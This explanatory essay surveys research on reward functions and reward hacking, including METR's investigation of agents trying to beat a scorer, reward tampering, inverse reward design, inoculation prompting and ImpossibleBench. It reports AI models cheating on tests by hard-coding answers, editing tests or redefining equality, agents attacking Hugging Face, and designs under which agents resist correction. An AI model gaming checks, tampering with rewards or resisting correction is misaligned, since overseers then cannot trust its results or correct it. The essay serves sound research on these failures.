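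Some agents risked failing their own tasks by taking part in experiments to get information for the group. An agent that cared only about its own score wouldn't normally do this. But METR notes that these agents sometimes believed the scorer would disqualify them anyway, so they may have had little to lose.

The researchers could read the agents' written reasoning, which is much better evidence than a list of their actions. But a model that writes "I need a higher score" may mean only that it is trying to do well. It may also be repeating something it has read about how AI systems think, or pursuing the score as a means to something else. The researchers also spent only six days at OpenAI, and had so much material that they relied heavily on AI agents they describe as often unreliable.

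In a better test, researchers would give similar agents tasks they can solve, tell them accurately how the scorer works, and choose cases where scoring well and doing the task require different actions. They would also need to compare models trained differently. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants outside investigators to examine whether particular reinforcement learning runs strengthened the misbehaviour, and whether it appeared suddenly. METR's own investigation didn't cover the earlier incidents in training, so it couldn't establish where the agents' determination to beat the scorer came from.

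## Does it help to show the agent its reward function?

Somebody has to program an agent's reward, because the agent can't simply perceive it in the world. Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020) therefore see little reason in *Reward Machines* to hide the reward function from the agent. The agent may have to discover how its environment works, but the designer already has the code for the reward. The agent, or the program that trains it, could use the code itself as well as the numbers it returns.

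### A reward with visible parts

Toro Icarte and colleagues propose writing the reward as a *reward machine*, a diagram of stages with rules for moving between them. Suppose a robot has to fetch coffee and take it to an office without stepping on any decorations. In the first stage, the robot has no coffee and can't earn any reward. Picking up coffee moves it to the second stage, where it earns a reward of 1 for reaching the office. Stepping on a decoration in either stage ends the episode with a reward of 0.

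If the robot enters the office without coffee, an ordinary learner learns only that this step earned no reward. But the training program has the rules for both stages, so it can calculate that the same step would have earned a reward of 1 in the second stage, and it adds that result to the training data as a *counterfactual experience*. The robot can then learn the way to the office before it has ever found the coffee.

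The counterfactual step is as accurate as the real one, because carrying coffee doesn't change how the robot moves. Toro Icarte and colleagues prove that a simple learner using such steps still reaches the best policy if it keeps trying every action in every state. The learner must be able to use experience that its current policy didn't produce, which plain REINFORCE can't do.

One of their tests used a simulated running robot with six joints, which earned a reward of 1,000 for each lap between two points. With counterfactual experience, the robot averaged nine laps per episode by the end of training. Without that experience, the same learning method (a neural-network version of the deterministic policy gradient) did no better than random movement after 30 million steps. Both versions received the current stage as input, so the gain came from using the rules to create extra experience.

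The method helped much less when the robot had to pass five points in a row and earned the reward only at the last. A robot that never gets near the last point earns no reward in any stage, real or counterfactual. Splitting the task into one sub-task per stage worked better on this task. But on the lap task, splitting taught the robot to run into each turn at full speed and overshoot, and it completed only about six laps.

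Counterfactual experience speeds up learning without changing the objective. It reuses moves the robot actually made, so it wouldn't have helped the CoinRun agents, which trained only on levels with the coin at the end.

### Building the reward into the agent

Hubinger wanted to reduce the ambiguity that sampled rewards leave about situations outside training. He asked how training could use a known reward function other than by sampling it, and listed several possibilities:

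- Engineers could put a differentiable copy of the reward function inside the network, which could then query it while choosing an action.
- They could put in several copies with adjustable parameters, to encourage the network to learn an algorithm with a similar objective. Hubinger called this version "pretty janky".
- They could use interpretability tools, which try to work out what a network's internal numbers represent, to find the network's own version of the reward and make it match the real one.
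- They could train a language model to turn a description of a reward function into good actions.
- They could build a planner like MuZero that learns everything it needs except the reward, and use the designer's code for that.

In CoinRun, the planner would simulate both running to the end of the level and touching the coin. The designer's code would give the first plan 0 and the second 10 wherever the coin was, even though the coin had always been at the end in training. But the code needs the coin's position as input, and MuZero's learned model has no entry labelled "coin". If the model had learned that the coin is always at the end, it could supply the wrong position, and the code would then score the wrong plan highly.

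Matthew Barnett, who reviewed the idea for a newsletter on AI alignment, leaned towards scepticism. He guessed that giving a current network a copy of the reward function would make it harder to train, and he wanted to see at least one approach that worked. Rohin Shah doubted that an intelligent agent would have separate parts for planning and reward. Even if it did, the planning part would learn about the reward only through its queries, which would leave the same ambiguity as sampling.

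Shah's objection applies best to a network that has learned fixed habits from past queries. An agent that runs the reward code on each new plan can score plans for the new situation. It is then limited by which plans it thinks of and how accurately it predicts their results.

### Judging the future by the present reward function

An agent that can score imagined futures can choose the one that is best according to its present reward function, rather than the one in which it will receive the most reward. The difference matters if the agent can change that function.

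Everitt and Hutter (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate this with an agent that moves rocks and diamonds into a goal area. Its reward is

$$R = \theta_d \times \text{diamonds} + \theta_r \times \text{rocks}$$

The designer sets $\theta_d = 1$ and $\theta_r = -1$, but the agent can flip either setting by standing on a particular tile. Suppose there are one diamond and three rocks:

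| Plan | Reward the agent would receive | Score by the present function |
|---|---|---|
| Bring in the diamond | 1 | 1 |
| Flip the rock setting and bring in everything | 4 | −2 |

An agent that maximises the reward it will receive chooses the second plan. An agent that scores both plans with its current reward function chooses the first, and so has no reason to touch the setting. Turner's robot left its reward button alone for much the same reason. Everitt and Hutter call scoring plans this way *current-reward-function optimisation* and trace it to work by Jürgen Schmidhuber in 2007. The agent must be able to query the function about states it hasn't visited and describe those states in a form the function accepts.

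The designer also has to decide what the agent should assume about its own future behaviour. Suppose the user plans to set $\theta_d$ to −1 tomorrow. An agent that takes this into account can predict that it will then remove the diamond, which is worse by today's reward function, so it has a reason to stop the user. Such an agent would protect its reward function from accidents but also resist correction.

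In Everitt and Hutter's other design, the agent plans as if it will always follow its current reward function. It has no reason to flip the setting or to stop the user from doing so, but it may start something that nobody can undo. For example, if the user wants only a million diamonds but the current function rewards every diamond, the agent will launch a diamond-making process that can't be stopped.

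Current-reward-function optimisation removes only the incentive to change the reward function. The agent could still manipulate the people whose feedback updates the function, or hold a picture in front of the camera that supplies its input. Everitt and Hutter treat these as separate problems, each with its own remedies. If the designer had set $\theta_r$ to +1 by mistake, the agent would fill the goal area with rocks without tampering with anything.

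Their analysis is also about an agent that plans this way. A network trained on sampled rewards may not plan this way, even if engineers give it access to the reward function's code.

### Treating the reward as evidence

If the reward function may be wrong, the agent needs to know in which situations to trust it. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) observes that a designer chooses a reward function with certain situations in mind. The reward function is good evidence of what the designer wants in those situations, but much weaker evidence elsewhere.

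They assume that the designer is more likely to choose a proxy if it leads to good behaviour in the training environment:

$$P(\text{proxy}\mid\text{true reward}) \propto e^{\beta V}$$

$V$ is the true value of the behaviour that the proxy produces there, and $\beta$ measures how good the designer is at choosing proxies. The agent knows the proxy and uses Bayes' rule to infer the true reward from it.

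Suppose each step costs a robot 1. In the training environment, the short route to the target takes four steps, two of them over grass, and a dirt route takes six. The designer penalises grass, so the robot takes the dirt route. Perhaps the designer really does mind the robot walking on grass, at a cost of 2 per square, or perhaps they don't mind at all. The dirt route is worth −6 either way, and the grass route is worth −8 if they mind and −4 if they don't. If the only other proxy they could have chosen had no grass penalty, then with $\beta = 1$,

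$$P(\text{penalty}\mid\text{minds}) = \frac{e^{-6}}{e^{-6}+e^{-8}} \approx 0.88 \qquad P(\text{penalty}\mid\text{doesn't mind}) = \frac{e^{-6}}{e^{-6}+e^{-4}} \approx 0.12$$

If the two possibilities were equally likely at the start, the robot should now be 88% sure that the designer minds.

The robot then comes across lava, which the designer never considered. The reward function has no penalty for lava, so a robot that takes the function literally will treat lava as harmless. But there was no lava in training, so a reward function with a lava penalty would have produced the same behaviour there. The missing penalty is therefore no evidence about whether lava is harmful, and the robot should keep the beliefs about lava it already had.

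Suppose the robot assigns a 10% probability to lava being harmful, in which case each square of it subtracts 10 from the reward. Every step also subtracts 1. Crossing takes four steps, two of them over lava, and going round takes eight. Crossing is worth −4 if lava is harmless and −24 if it isn't, which gives a probability-weighted average of −6. Going round is worth −8. A robot that maximises the average would still cross, so uncertainty alone isn't enough to keep it off the lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues have the robot compare the worst cases instead, −24 and −8, and it goes round.

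In their simulations, this method helped robots avoid lava even when they had no lava detector and saw only 50 raw measurements for each square. It worked less well when a classifier first labelled every square as grass, dirt or target, because the classifier could mistake lava for a target.

A robot this cautious would also avoid a pot of gold that the designer hadn't mentioned. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect the robot will need to ask the designer about such cases. The method also works only if something close to the true reward is among the possibilities the robot considers. The experiments covered only rewards that were weighted sums of features.

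In unfamiliar situations, Hubinger wanted the agent to apply the designer's code, whereas Hadfield-Menell and colleagues want it to be wary of doing so. Hubinger's advice is better for CoinRun, because the designer did want the agent to get the coin, but it would be disastrous in the lava example. An agent can't tell these cases apart just by reading the code, because it also needs to know which situations the designer had thought about.

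### Models that can read the rules

Language models can read a description of what the designer wants, so the designer can explain an objective that nobody can write as a formula. The grader can mark answers against written rules in the form of a *rubric*, a list of what a good answer should contain. The designer can choose separately whether to let the model read the rules. Mehta and colleagues' coding agent, for example, could read its specification but not its tests.

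Suppose a rubric for medical answers gives a point for mentioning a drug's side effects. A model that can see the rubric can include side effects from the start, while one that can't may need many attempts to discover that they earn a point. But the model that sees the rubric can also earn the point by listing every side effect ever reported, which isn't much use to a patient who wants to know what to watch for.

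Engineers can also put descriptions of good behaviour into a model's earlier training, but this may have little effect on how it acts. OpenAI tested this in *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026), using three versions of a model similar to o4-mini. One version trained on 230,000 documents in which AI systems chose the right action, one on documents in which they chose the wrong action, and one on neither. All three then went through reinforcement learning on maths, coding and reasoning.

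The first version did best on multiple-choice questions about situations like those in the documents. But the three versions' average scores didn't differ significantly on tests where the models acted as agents. These tests included coding problems that a model could pass only by cheating. The documents were mostly fictional scenarios rather than rules, so this is only indirect evidence about written specifications. OpenAI suggests future research on teaching models their specification and showing them how to reason about it.

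### Giving permission to cheat

If designers know that a reward can be exploited, they can tell the model so. In *inoculation prompting*, they ask for the unwanted behaviour in the training prompts, then leave out the request when people use the model.

Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, used supervised learning to train a 7-billion-parameter model on programs that passed a visible test by hard-coding the answer. With ordinary training prompts, the model learned to do the same. When the training prompts instead asked for code that would pass only the given test, the resulting model hard-coded less and wrote more correct programs when later given ordinary prompts. With two of the four wordings of this request, it wrote more correct programs than before training, even though every training example hard-coded the answer.

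One possible explanation is that training changes a model less when the behaviour is already likely. For a softmax policy, the gradient of the chosen action's log-probability with respect to its logit is 1 minus the action's probability. If the model hard-codes with probability 0.05 under an ordinary prompt, the gradient is 0.95. If a prompt that requests hard-coding raises the probability to 0.9, the gradient falls to 0.1.

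Wichers and colleagues found some support for this idea. In four of the five cases they examined, prompts that drew out more of the bad behaviour before training tended to work better, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90. But in the hard-coding experiment, the prompts worked even though none of them drew out any hacking before training, so this can't be the whole explanation. The method can also be sensitive to wording. In an experiment on flattery, changing "Behave as if" to "Respond as if" made one prompt much less effective.

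In reinforcement learning, the prompt also affects which attempts the model makes. *Countdown-Code* (2026) reports that two Qwen models exploited a loophole in nearly 100% of attempts with an inoculation prompt, and almost never after the researchers removed the prompt. Designers want the cheating to stop when they remove the prompt, but a model that cheats in nearly every training attempt gets very little practice at the real task.

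Permission to cheat can also limit how far cheating spreads to other misbehaviour, as Anthropic's 2025 experiment suggested. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) tested whether the permission has to be in the prompt. They used GRPO to train Llama-3.3-70B on 103 coding problems with incorrect tests, and gave it hints about how to cheat. They measured misalignment with automated audits and two scenarios in which the model could blackmail someone or frame a colleague.

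Models that learned to cheat without permission had misalignment scores between 0.25 and 0.36. Models whose prompts permitted cheating scored about the same as models that hadn't learned to cheat. In another version, the prompts gave no permission, but the model had first trained on about 56,000 documents presenting reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find weaknesses. It defended this view when questioned and in debate. After it learned to cheat, its scores were between 0.37 and 0.55, worse than those of the models that had neither permission nor these documents. It also learned to cheat sooner.

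Jose and Stastny suggest that the documents strengthened the model's association between reward hacking and misalignment. Documents that created a new association, between reward hacking and particular ethical views, worked better than documents meant to override an existing one. So a model may generalise badly from training on a reward even if it expresses the right opinion about that reward.

The evidence for inoculation prompting is also mixed. Jose and Stastny cite an outside replication that found no measurable benefit on the models it tested. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with a prompt telling it to be a malicious assistant. The model still gave misaligned answers under several other prompts, including a harmless one.

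*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) makes a related proposal to label training data with the kind of evaluation used to score it. The model could then learn how behaviour under weak checks differs from behaviour under strong ones, instead of treating all rewards as equally reliable. The paper tests this only in two small proof-of-concept experiments.

### Showing or hiding the tests

Showing a coding agent its reward function can simply mean letting it read the tests. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) examines what models do when the tests they can see contradict the written specification. The researchers changed the tests in two existing sets of coding problems. In one problem, for example, the correct answer for one input is 2, but the altered test expects 3. The instructions tell the model to follow the specification over the tests, so it can pass only by cheating.

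When one expected answer was wrong, GPT-5 passed 76% of the tasks based on SWE-bench, which involve changes to real software, but only 2.9% of the simpler tasks based on LiveCodeBench. The models had both the designer's intention in plain English and the faulty proxy, and on realistic tasks they often followed the proxy.

Changing the instructions made a big difference on the simpler tasks. With tests that contradicted each other, GPT-5 and o3 cheated more than 85% of the time when instructed only to follow the specification and leave the tests alone. When instructed to stop and explain any faulty tests, GPT-5 cheated 1% of the time and o3 33%. On the SWE-bench tasks, stricter instructions reduced GPT-5's rate only from 66% to 54%.

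Letting the models report a faulty task worked better there. It cut cheating from 54% to 9% for GPT-5 and from 49% to 12% for o3, but had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1. Much of the OpenAI models' cheating seems to have happened because they had no other acceptable way to finish.

Zhong and colleagues also tried hiding the tests. This reduced successful cheating to nearly zero, but the models also solved fewer of the original, solvable problems. The drop in cheating may not mean that the models were less willing to cheat, because a model can hardly match a wrong answer that it can't see.

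Making the tests read-only stopped the models from editing them and restored the models' performance on the original problems. This was especially effective for Claude Opus 4.1, which cheated mostly by editing the tests. But models could still recognise the test inputs, or redefine "equals" so that every comparison returned true.

These experiments tested models that had already been trained, so they don't show what a model would learn from training with visible or hidden tests. Visible tests can speed up learning and clarify what the designer meant when the specification is vague. But if the tests have gaps, a model that can read them may find those gaps without trial and error. METR thought this might partly explain why o3 cheated so much on RE-Bench. Hiding the tests leaves the gaps in place and gives a capable agent a reason to investigate, as the agents that attacked Hugging Face did.
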